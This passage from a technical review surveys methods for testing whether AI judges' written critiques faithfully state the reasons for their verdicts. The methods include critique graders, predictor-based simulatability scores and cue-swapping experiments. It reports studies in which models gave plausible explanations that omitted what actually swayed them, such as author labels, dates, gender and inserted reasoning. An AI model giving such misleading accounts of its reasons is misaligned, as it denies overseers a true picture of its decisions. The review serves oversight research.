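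Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found the same pattern with 12 judges that compared pairs of responses in seven languages. In a follow-up, people read 390 of the judges' explanations without seeing the question or the responses, and said which response each explanation favoured. When the judge disagreed with the human preference, readers could still identify the judge's choice from 87 percent of the explanations, and from only 2 percent did they pick the response that people preferred.

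Mikhailov and colleagues also used an automatic grader, a model that estimates whether one text implies another. It did worse at this task, recovering the judge's mistaken choice from only 70 percent of the same explanations, so some apparent contradictions were the grader's errors. A choice counted as mistaken if it differed from the preference of a single human annotator, so some of these choices may have been reasonable.

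The form of the verdict can also affect whether the critique supports it. Zhang and colleagues found that critiques supported true-or-false verdicts more often than ratings from 0 to 10 in seven of eight settings. This may be because a critique can easily justify "false" but rarely explains why a response deserves a 6 instead of a 7.

### Correct symptoms, wrong causes

Jin and Chen also had their grader, GPT-4o, check explanations against an answer key when a reviewer had rightly rejected a buggy program. The key had one label for the type of bug and another for its symptom, such as incorrect output. Explanations matched the symptom in 91 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the reviewer and the set of tasks, but matched the type of bug in only 38 to 75 percent.

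In one example, a function that should count the digits of a number stopped its loop at the wrong value. The reviewer correctly predicted that the output would be wrong, but attributed this to missing counting logic. A grader that checked only whether the explanation identified a real problem could pass this explanation, even though it might lead a programmer to rewrite the wrong part of the code.

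The high scores for symptoms are weak evidence of faithfulness, since "this will produce incorrect output" is true of most bugs. The low scores for causes do not establish that the critiques are unfaithful, because a reviewer may have misread the loop and accurately reported what it thought it saw, like the judge that misread the drug name.

### Earlier graders and their agreement with people

In *CriticEval*, Lan and colleagues test graders with a task they call meta-feedback. Four models wrote critiques of responses to nine kinds of task, including summaries, translation, mathematics and code. Three experts scored the critiques, and the researchers measured how closely other models' scores correlated with the experts'. GPT-4-turbo's correlation was 0.66 when it had a reference critique to consult and 0.47 when it did not. The average for people was 0.79.

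Most graders were much weaker, especially on summaries, the kind of text in the running example. Averaged over all the models tested, the correlation with experts was close to zero for critiques of summaries and between 0.20 and 0.26 for critiques of mathematics and code. Many of these models were small and all are now old, so the gap between tasks is more informative than the correlations themselves. A grader validated on code may not be reliable on summaries.

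Gu and colleagues' grader, Digital Socrates, evaluates explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions about science and everyday life. It identifies the main flaw in an explanation, assigns the flaw to one of eight categories, suggests a correction and scores the explanation from 0 to 5. One category covers consistency, for answers that do not match the explanation's conclusion. Others include incorrect information and missing reasoning steps.

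The larger version of Digital Socrates, with 13 billion parameters, gave scores within one point of people's in 87 percent of cases, though that is a generous standard on a six-point scale. The correlation between its scores and people's was 0.73. People rated 82 percent of its critiques as good, compared with 92 percent of GPT-4's. The separate categories are probably more useful than the scores to someone debugging a model, because two explanations can both score 2 for different reasons.

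### Whether graders notice planted faults

Agreement with people is a weak test of a grader if people miss the same faults. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, avoided this problem by planting faults. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step, and had a model rewrite one middle step to sound plausible but not follow. They tested three models as graders, first on a single step with the steps before it, and then on the whole solution. They also ran both tests on the original solutions to count false alarms.

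| Grader | Detects the planted fault (single step) | Flags a sound step | Finds the exact step (whole solution) | Flags a sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

When they read whole solutions, the graders reported a fault somewhere in 88 to 94 percent of the altered ones, but they also flagged sound solutions. If one solution in ten were faulty and o4-mini kept the rates above, then out of 1,000 solutions it would flag about 94 of the 100 faulty ones and about 364 of the 900 sound ones. Only about one flag in five would be correct.

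Omissions were harder to judge. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70 percent of the steps in the middle of each solution, the graders still gave average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. The reference score, from a copy of GPT-4.1 that could see the deleted steps, averaged 2.2. Graders may therefore score a critique too highly when it mentions one of a judge's reasons and leaves out the rest. The three graders date from 2025, and newer models may catch more, but a tester would still need to measure how often they raise false alarms.

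Mittal and Arike call reasoning faithful when each step follows from the earlier ones and no essential step is missing. A reader can check both from the text alone, so their benchmark tests whether graders can assess the text, not whether they can identify what caused an answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) comes closer to testing the latter. It contains more than 1,000 pieces of written reasoning from four models. Experts labelled more than 300 of these as failing to reflect how the model reached its answer. But the experts could not observe that process, so matching their labels only shows that a grader can recognise reasoning that looks unfaithful to experts.

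### How graders go wrong

Small changes to a grader's prompt can make it lenient or harsh. Overton's grader gave almost everything high ratings until he added three lines telling it to be harsh but fair. Its average rating for the coherence of its own explanations then fell from 4.86 to 3.63, while its rating for another model's explanations fell only from 4.89 to 4.50. Overton did not compare either version with human ratings, so the harsher one may have been more accurate or merely stricter. Leniency is a particular risk when the grader has nothing to compare a critique with. Girrbach and colleagues found that judges without a reference tend to be generous because most responses look strong in isolation.

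Graders can also reward length and polish. According to *MM-CRITIC* (2025), GPT-4.1 tended to give higher scores to longer and more elaborate critiques, even though it had reference critiques to compare them with. Lan and colleagues found no such tendency in GPT-4 when its references were short and precise. Longer critiques may sometimes deserve their higher scores, so a tester could check whether length alone raises the score by padding a critique with sentences that add no information and having the grader score it again.

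Faults can also be harder to notice in fluent prose. In Mittal and Arike's study, the planted faults that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than those it missed. It caught 93 percent of changed numbers but only 81 percent of moderate rewrites, which altered more of the wording but still read well. Critiques of essays and summaries contain few symbols, so their faults may be harder to catch than these results suggest.

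The grader may also share the judge's mistakes. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with one another more than with people (kappa 0.46 against 0.28), and on 8.9 percent of comparisons all five chose a verdict that people had rejected. Using a grader from another company may not help much, since judges from the same family agreed with each other about as often as judges from different families. However, in nine of 12 pairings between a judge and a related model, the judge favoured that model's responses by 5 to 11 percentage points more than expected.

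The overlap was smaller on planted faults, where Mittal and Arike's three graders all caught the same 79.8 percent. The researchers estimate that combining the three could raise detection above 98 percent, but if a flag from any one grader counted, their false alarms would add up too.

### Making the grades more reliable

Asking one question per call is the usual advice, but the evidence for it is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that judging all the criteria in a rubric at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and made the smaller of two judges more likely to say that a response met a criterion. Mikhailov and colleagues found that when judges also had to explain their judgements, separate calls scored 3.0 points lower than combined ones on their measure of agreement with people. Without explanations, the difference was only 0.2 points. Neither study tested the grading of critiques.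 It is still useful to ask about truth, consistency and specificity separately, because a single combined grade does not show where a critique failed.

Each claim in a critique needs its own grade. The grading prompt in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) instructs the grader to judge separately whether a reply answered, conceded, partly met or ignored each demand in a critique, without deciding which side is right. A critique grader could similarly mark each claim as true, false or impossible to check.

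With a human critique for comparison, the tester can count matching claims. The prompt in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) computes

precision = matching claims / claims in the model's critique

recall = matching claims / claims in the human critique

and combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose that an expert says the summary omits the sample size, the dose and the side effects. The judge's one-claim critique then has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and a combined score of 0.5. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) adds two safeguards: each of the model's reasons can match only one human reason, and a generic reason earns nothing. These scores show how far the judge's stated reasons resemble an expert's, not whether the judge acted on them.

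Requiring the grader to quote its evidence makes a grade easier to check. Jin and Chen recommend that code reviewers cite the exact requirement a program breaks and give an input that shows the failure. When a summary leaves out a trial's sample size, the grader can quote the number from the trial report, but it has to search the whole summary to confirm that the number is missing.

Finally, the tester can check the grader by planting errors in the critiques. A good grader should fail a critique for truth if it says the summary omits the dose when the dose is there, for consistency if it praises the summary despite the score of 2, and for specificity if it says only that the summary "could be stronger". It should pass the unaltered critique on all three. The tester can't plant a faithfulness error this way, because the same words can state the model's real reasons in one case and not in another.

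### What a high grade supports

If a grader has passed these checks, a high grade is good evidence that a critique is true, fits the verdict and gives a reviser something to work on. It is weaker evidence that the revision will succeed, since a true complaint can still come with advice that fails. Lan and colleagues had InternLM2-20B correct mathematics and code using critiques from different sources. When it used its own critiques, which had an average grade of 7.53, 10.3 percent of its corrections passed. With human-corrected critiques, which scored 8 by definition, 50.5 percent passed, although the average grade was less than half a point higher. The people who prepared those critiques had the right answers, which probably explains much of the difference in pass rates.

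A high grade gives little reason to trust the judge, since the unfaithful critique about the sample size would also earn one. A low grade for truth is equally weak evidence that a critique is unfaithful. A clear contradiction between the judgement and the critique is more informative. If a judge rejects a program but its critique only praises the code, the critique has left out whatever led to the rejection.

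## Having a second model predict verdicts from the critique

A predictor reads the critique and predicts what score the judge will give to other texts, and the tester compares these predictions with the judge's actual scores. In the running example, the critique "The summary omits the sample size" implies that a summary of the same length that included the sample size would score above 2, but the judge would still give it a 2. A predictor that relied on the critique would get this score wrong. That error would be evidence that the critique doesn't state the judge's real reason, and a critique grader could not get this evidence from the text alone.

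A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applies this idea to explanations. An observer reads an input, the model's output and its explanation, infers how the model works, and either predicts the output for a new input or decides that the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. A good explanation is general, in that it supports predictions about unseen inputs, and precise, in that those predictions are right. "The summary could be stronger" isn't general, because it implies nothing about any other summary. The critique about the sample size is general but imprecise, because the predictions it supports are often wrong.

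### The procedure and the score

Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They developed it partly because newer models rarely fall for the planted hints that older tests relied on. Applied to a judge, it has four steps:

1. The judge gives a verdict on a text and a critique that explains it.
2. The tester chooses related texts that differ from the original in a few respects.
3. The predictor sees the original text, the verdict and a related text, and predicts the judge's verdict on the related text. It makes the same prediction again with the critique added.
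4. The judge gives its real verdict on the related text, and the tester marks both predictions.

The difference in accuracy shows how much the critique helped. But a predictor that is already right 90 percent of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the largest possible gain. They call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

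If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without the critique and 79 percent with it, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 0.30. This means the predictor makes 30 percent fewer errors with the critique. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction with the critique, 0 means the critique didn't help, and a negative value means it made the predictions worse.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which used both people and language models as predictors, reports the plain difference in accuracy. It notes that a difference near zero may only mean that accuracy was already high. Normalizing corrects for this but makes the result unstable when few errors remain. If a predictor is right on 95 of 100 texts without the critique, one more correct prediction raises the NSG by 0.20.

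The predictor's instructions should distinguish the verdict the judge is likely to give from the correct one. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) instructs its predictor to predict another AI's behaviour, not to answer the question itself. It also has the predictor work out what the AI's reasoning relied on and apply the same process to the new question.

### Critiques that give the verdict away

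It would be simpler to have the predictor guess the verdict that came with the critique, but a critique can reveal that verdict without explaining it. For example, "This summary barely deserves its 2" gives the score but no reason for it. This is called leakage, and it is very common. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85 percent of the time for a set of commonsense questions, and about 97 percent of the time for a set of questions about how two sentences are logically related.

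Leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, so Hase and colleagues adjusted for it instead of discarding the explanations that leaked. Their predictor guesses the model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. An explanation counts as leaking if the predictor can get the answer from the explanation alone. The researchers then calculate the gain from adding the explanation to the input, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two:

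adjusted score = (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations) / 2

In a hypothetical set of 100 critiques, 90 leak. For those 90, the predictor gets 81 verdicts right from the text alone and all 90 with the critique, a gain of 10 percentage points. For the other ten, it gets six right from the text alone and five with the critique, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises from 87 to 95 percent, but the adjusted score is zero.

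The adjustment made a large difference. With one model's explanations of the sentence pairs, the predictor recovered 93.7 percent of the answers, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the predictor. Human explanations scored 4.3 points on the same task. Hase and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate the explanations. The ratings did not track the adjusted score, and whether an explanation leaked the answer best predicted a high rating. People may therefore find a critique convincing partly because it makes the verdict obvious.

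The adjusted score also has weaknesses. When three of the researchers took the predictor's place on 600 examples, their scores for individual explanations correlated only moderately with the model's, at 0.29. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) point out that the score is undefined when every explanation leaks and can be high for worthless explanations when all but one leak. This is a serious problem for judges' critiques, because a critique that accompanies a 2 will nearly always sound negative.

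Testing the predictor on other inputs deals with leakage more directly. In the procedure of Mayne and colleagues, the predictor knows the original verdict with or without the critique, so a critique that only repeats the verdict adds nothing. They also tried a baseline in which the predictor saw only the new question. Against this baseline, the apparent gain was largest for Qwen3 0.6B, whose explanations had helped least on the main measure. That model gave nearly the same answer to every question, so a predictor could learn a lot from seeing one answer, regardless of the explanation.

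A critique can still leak information about the verdict if the recorded verdict is coarse. For example, calling a summary "a narrow fail" indicates that a small improvement might be enough to pass, without giving any reason for the failure. A tester can reduce this leakage by giving the predictor the judge's expected score in both conditions.

### Explanations as teaching material

Pruthi and colleagues made an early attempt to measure explanations by how much they improve another model's predictions. They trained student models to imitate a teacher model from examples of its answers, giving explanations to some students but not others. All the students then predicted the teacher's answers to new examples without seeing any explanations. Pruthi and colleagues compare this to an applicant studying a university's past admissions decisions. If the committee also publishes its reasons, and these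 help the applicant predict future decisions, the reasons were informative.

The explanations were highlighted words, not critiques. In a first check with people as the teachers, a student model trained on 600 film reviews matched people's labels 75.5 percent of the time, and 81.5 percent when it also learned from passages that people had highlighted. With 1,200 reviews, the gain fell to 2.9 points.

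Pruthi and colleagues also tried to cheat their own test. They highlighted the first tenth of the words in every review that the teacher had called positive, and the next tenth in every review it had called negative. Because their position reveals the verdict, these highlights would earn a perfect score in some tests that show explanations to the predictor. In one comparison with 2,000 examples, the highlights lowered the student's accuracy from 92.6 to 88.3 percent. Highlighting the words that the teacher's attention mechanism weighted most heavily raised it to 95.2 percent.

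The results depend on whether the student can learn from explanations. When 30 people took the student's place, those who saw random highlights scored 75 percent, compared with 68 and 69 percent for two real methods, but none of the differences was statistically significant. More recently, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trained a separate student for each type of explanation to compare how much each type helped.

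To use this design on a judge, a tester would train one student model on a few thousand of the judge's scores and another on the same scores with their critiques. Both would then score new summaries. This would show whether the judge's critiques are informative as a set, but not whether the critique about the sample size is faithful.

### Predictors that do the task themselves

A capable predictor can ignore the explanation and answer the question itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of simpler programs that sort texts into categories. The programs were wrong on half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50 percent. Without examples or explanations, predictors still scored above 70 percent on several datasets, which means they shared at least 40 percent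 of the programs' errors. Adding explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four predictors. On one set of film reviews, the predictions matched the correct label nearly every time, whatever the prompt included.

Explicitly telling the predictors to simulate the program generally lowered their scores, so a well-worded prompt may not solve the problem. Hiding the category names, a remedy from earlier research, created another problem. An explanation that only linked "Class 0" to the word "surgeon" beat every real method of the same type, although it contained nothing about how the program worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including a worthless explanation like this for comparison, using several predictors, and choosing extra cases that the model under test got wrong.

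The last recommendation is especially important when testing a judge. A predictor can grade the new summary itself, so if the judge is usually sensible, the predictor will usually be right without the critique. The test therefore needs many texts on which the judge's verdict differs from a competent grader's.

A low NSG can also mean that the judge is easy to predict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that changed a model's behaviour to fit its own stated rules. The accuracy of predictors that never saw the rules rose from 73.0 to 78.5 percent, which lowered the NSG because there was less left for the rules to explain. Testers should therefore report both accuracies alongside the NSG.

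### How much explanations helped, and when they misled

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of related questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets contained records about people, with questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. In these datasets, the two questions in a pair were about real records that differed in at most two features. The seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. The five predictor models were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

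Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy on average, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors.

| Model that explained its answers | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
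| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend, and Gemma 3 4B had the highest NSG. In the Qwen3 family, the explanations written for users helped predictors more than the models' raw reasoning did. The reasoning was about five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find.

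Randomness in the models' answers prevented a perfect score. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor that knew Qwen3 32B's most common answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 77.8 percent. The measured NSG was 35.6 percent, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

Part of the gain may have little to do with the reasons in the explanations. Without an explanation, the predictors too often expected a different answer to the related question. When the model had given the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases. Explanations cut this to between 12 and 20 percent. An explanation could reduce these errors by making the original answer seem well founded, even if it gave the wrong reasons.

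In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one driving dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although its earlier explanation had not mentioned gender. A critique grader would probably have approved of that explanation, since it is coherent and supports the choice.

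Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but their count includes any case in which all five predictors were wrong with the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. Each model also answered each question only once, so some of the reversals may have been due to chance. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two records differed in education, but not if they differed in race, sex or age, so there was little sign that the models were generally concealing social bias.

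### Whether models know their own reasons

If any sensible explanation helps a predictor, a positive NSG is weak evidence of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues therefore compared each model's own explanations with substitutes from models in other families. They used the three best models in each of the five families.

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
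|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The substitutes provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Most of the NSG therefore reflects what any capable model would say about the case, and only the small remainder could reflect self-knowledge. The remainder seems real, since it appeared in every family, including Gemma 3. Gemma 3 models don't write out reasoning before they answer, so access to private reasoning can't fully explain it.

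One pair of explanations shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired saleswoman would leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time there, while Claude stressed her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. When the related record showed her with a longer time at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer but Claude did not. All five predictors were right about both models when they read each model's own explanation, and wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

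Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model's decisions that an outsider could not get from its inputs and outputs. But the outsiders in this comparison were not trying to explain the model in question. Claude, for example, was explaining its own prediction about the saleswoman rather than GPT-5.2's. An outsider who had studied several hundred of GPT-5.2's predictions might have noticed how much weight it gives to time in the job and explained the decision better than GPT-5.2 did. A fair test of privileged knowledge would include such an outsider.

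Similarity is another possible explanation. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, note that a model resembles itself more than any other model, so its answers will tend to fit its own behaviour best even if it can't introspect. They measured which of two sentences each of 21 open models assigned the higher probability, then asked the models which sentence was better English. If the models could introspect, each model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. Song and colleagues found no such advantage once they accounted for similarity.

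Their study covered grammar and word prediction, so it does not directly contradict the results on medical and employment records. But Mayne and colleagues took every substitute from a different family, so their comparison can't separate self-knowledge from similarity. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found signs of both. After training for the task, models explained their own computations better than other models did, including more capable ones. Explanations were also better when the model writing them was more similar to the model being described.

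A model might also have learned general facts about itself during training, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge in their post. A judge that had learned of its tendency to favour thorough summaries could write "not thorough enough" without any access to how it reached this particular score of 2. The critique would often be right, but it would be wrong when the judge had an unusual reason. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view of earlier experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour. It accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but concludes that this doesn't show awareness of their own processing.

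Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection not be solvable from the input alone. They re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When they derived the labels from scrambled data, so that the labels no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the text, one model's accuracy fell almost to the level expected from always guessing the most common label. By the same standard, the complaint about the missing sample size is not evidence of self-knowledge, because almost any capable model could make it.

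Self-knowledge would be most valuable for detecting biases, but the evidence that models have it there is discouraging. *Looking Inward* (2024), whose approach Mayne and colleagues followed, found that models had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway their own answers. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models estimated the randomness setting used to generate a text no better than chance, whether the text was their own or another model's. On current evidence, a tester has little reason to assume that a judge's own critique reveals more than an outsider's would. It is better to give the predictor both critiques and compare how well it predicts from each.

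### Applying the test to critiques and scores

Mayne and colleagues had yes-or-no answers to predict, while many judges give scores. Counting only exact matches would treat a prediction of 3 and a prediction of 5 as equally wrong when the judge gives a 2. A tester can use the average size of the error instead:

gain = (average error without critique − average error with critique) / average error without critique

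This has the same form as NSG, because 1 minus accuracy is the error rate. If predictions are off by 0.8 points on average without the critique and 0.6 with it, the gain is 0.25.

The judge's score for each related text, like the original verdict, should come from several runs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would this change your answer?*, which studied how edits to a prompt changed a model's behaviour. They sampled 30 responses to each version of the prompt. They counted an edit as effective if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15, and they left out the cases in between.

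The choice of related texts matters more than the formula. In the running example, the tester could vary the length of the summary and the presence of the sample size separately:

| Related summary | Score the critique suggests | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Same length, sample size added | Above 2 | 2 |
| Padded to a paragraph, sample size still missing | 2 | 4 |
| Padded to a paragraph, sample size added | Above 2 | 4 |
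| Reworded at the same length, sample size still missing | 2 | 2 |

With equal numbers of each kind, a predictor that followed the critique would be right half the time about whether the score rises. But among real summaries, longer ones usually include the sample size and shorter ones usually don't. If 90 of 100 related summaries followed this pattern, the predictor would be right 90 percent of the time. If it was right 70 percent of the time without the critique, the NSG would be 0.67, even though the critique is unfaithful.

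Mayne and colleagues had good reasons to prefer real records. Artificial edits can produce absurd cases, such as an executive on an entry-level salary, and changing one feature at a time misses how features interact. But in real texts certain features usually occur together, so a tester can't tell which one the judge responded to. Testers can use real summaries to find out whether a critique helps people predict the judge's verdicts in ordinary use, but they also need edited summaries to find out whether the critique identifies the cause of the verdict.

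Related texts can also be too different from the original. A critique of one trial's summary doesn't mention the facts needed to judge whether another trial's summary leaves out something important. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, NSG fell as the records differed in more features. It was also low when they switched from records to prose questions about social stereotypes, which another model had altered. Qwen3 32B's NSG on these was 9.4 percent and Gemma 3 27B's was 2.9 percent. The subject may be part of the reason, since NSG also averaged only 6.0 percent for the driving dilemmas.

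A short critique such as "The summary omits the sample size" gives a predictor little to use, because it doesn't show how much the omission mattered or whether anything else did. By contrast, the prompts in that study asked for explanations, sometimes detailed ones, and the Qwen3 models' explanations averaged 135 words. A tester with only short critiques could ask the judge what would have changed its score, but would then be testing the answer to that question rather than the critiques the judge normally writes.

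The result also depends on the predictor. A weak predictor may miss what a good critique implies, and a strong one may need less help. Explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker predictors by 11 to 12 points and that of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash by about 5. Even after normalizing, the gain is roughly a third for the weaker predictors and just under a quarter for the stronger ones, although they did not all predict the same number of pairs. The five predictors still ranked the 18 models in a similar order. A tester can therefore compare judges using the same predictors for all of them, but shouldn't compare NSGs from different studies.

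Making a critique more fluent may earn it a better grade without helping a predictor. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting explanations to be more fluent did not necessarily make a model's behaviour easier to predict. Access to the judge's internal activity may not help much either. Karvonen and colleagues gave their predictor three tools for interpreting a model's activity, and it did no better than when it read only the conversation.

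NSG is an average, so a good score can hide bad cases. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of 33.7 percent overall but −30.4 percent on the driving dilemmas, where its explanations made predictions worse. A judge's critiques could likewise be informative about news summaries and misleading about medical trials. To test a single critique, the tester could write 20 variants of one summary, but each prediction would then change the accuracy by 5 percentage points, so only a large effect would be noticeable. The tester would also already have the judge's scores for all 20 variants, and could see directly whether they rose with length or with the sample size.

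## Changing the input or the critique and watching the verdict

A tester can also check a critique without a predictor, by changing the critique or the input and seeing whether the judge's verdict changes. Researchers edit the critique and have the judge score the text again, which shows whether the score depends on the critique. They also change the input, either by adding a label or hint that should make no difference or by altering what the text contains. These changes show what affects the verdict, which the tester can compare with the reasons the judge gave.

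### Editing the critique and scoring again

Terentowicz and colleagues had their three judges list the errors in a text before scoring it from 1 to 5. Each entry in the list was a triple, consisting of the passage with the error, an explanation of the problem, and a severity from 1 to 5. The researchers then edited the list and had the judge score the same text again. If L is the original list and L′ the edited one, they compared scores drawn from

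Pr(V | D, L) and Pr(V | D, L′)

If the score depends on the list, it should rise when the errors become milder and fall when they become worse. The table gives the share of scores that changed at all, from the least to the most responsive combination of judge and dataset.

| Edit to the list of errors | Stories | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the severity numbers by 2 | 21–35% | 21–48% |
| Reword the explanations to sound milder by 2 | 34–59% | 19–47% |
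| Do both | 65–93% | 43–86% |
| Raise the numbers by 2 and reword to match | 26–75% | 36–79% |
| Add one critical error that covers the whole text | 19–44% | 24–71% |

Removing all but one of the listed errors changed only 32 to 37 percent of scores. Most story scores stayed the same with the critical error, even though it had the highest severity and an explanation that it "completely compromises the quality of this text". Removing errors even lowered the score in 1 to 3 percent of cases, and in up to 18 percent for some judges and criteria.

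Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that judges often ignore the severity numbers and respond more to the wording. This mostly holds when the edits made the errors milder. When the edits made the errors worse by 2, Gemma and Qwen responded more to the numbers on every dataset.

Part of the weak response may come from the scale. A text that already has a 1 can't score lower, and small changes may show up only in expected scores. The judge can also still see the text, so if someone deletes "omits the sample size" from the critique, the judge can notice again that the summary omits it. If someone adds a critical error to the critique that isn't in the text, a careful judge should ignore it.

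The test therefore measures causal faithfulness, which is whether the score depends on the critique. A judge that accurately lists the faults it noticed but scores by rereading the text would do badly on this test. A judge whose score changes a lot when the critique is changed may simply believe whatever it reads. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that, for judges inspecting the work of AI agents, adding a line that stated a fault was present changed verdicts far more than adding an instruction to check for it. A tester could insert another model's critique to find out whether the judge gives its own critique more weight.

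None of this applies to a critique written after the score, because that critique can't have affected the score. The tester could show the judge the edited critique and ask for a new score, but that would test a different procedure, in which the critique comes first.

If the judge reasons before scoring and writes its critique last, the tester can edit the reasoning and see whether the critique mentions the change. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a similar experiment with ordinary questions. The researchers inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning, which made the models much less likely to give the answer named in the thought, and then asked the models to explain their answers. When the inserted thought was plausible, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it 35.3 percent of the time and Qwen3 8B 14.2 percent. When it was extreme, the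 rates were 5.1 and 1.0 percent.

### Adding a cue that should not matter

A tester can also leave the critique alone and add irrelevant information to the judge's prompt. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual version, in which the tester adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, its explanation counts as faithful if it mentions the hint and unfaithful if it doesn't.

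Turpin and colleagues also asked models ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups. They added weak evidence that could justify choosing either person, which gave models a plausible reason to cite for a biased choice. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' explanations could mask social bias in this way.

Marioriyad and colleagues adapted the test to judges that choose between two responses. They labelled one response as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, for example, and then swapped the labels. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, and calculated

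verdict shift = share choosing response 1 with label A − share choosing response 1 with label B

acknowledgement rate = share of critiques that mention the label

The verdict shift is in percentage points. These are some of the more striking results:

| Judge | Texts | Labels | Verdict shift | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
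| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Factual answers | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku favoured stories with the recent date but never mentioned the date. Qwen3 235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although its choices barely shifted with it. Across all the labels and judges, the average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers, while the acknowledgement rates were 2 and 10 percent. Standards of quality are vaguer for stories, which may let labels influence the verdict more and give judges more respectable reasons to cite instead. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of judges, reported an acknowledgement rate of zero in every condition.

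The acknowledgement rates are averages over all the pairs, so Gemma may have mentioned the date mainly where it made no difference. The verdict shift is a net figure, so if ethnicity changed ten of Qwen's verdicts in one direction and ten in the other, the shift would be zero even though some of Qwen's mentions of ethnicity were faithful. A tester should therefore check, pair by pair, whether the critiques mention the label when swapping it changed the verdict.

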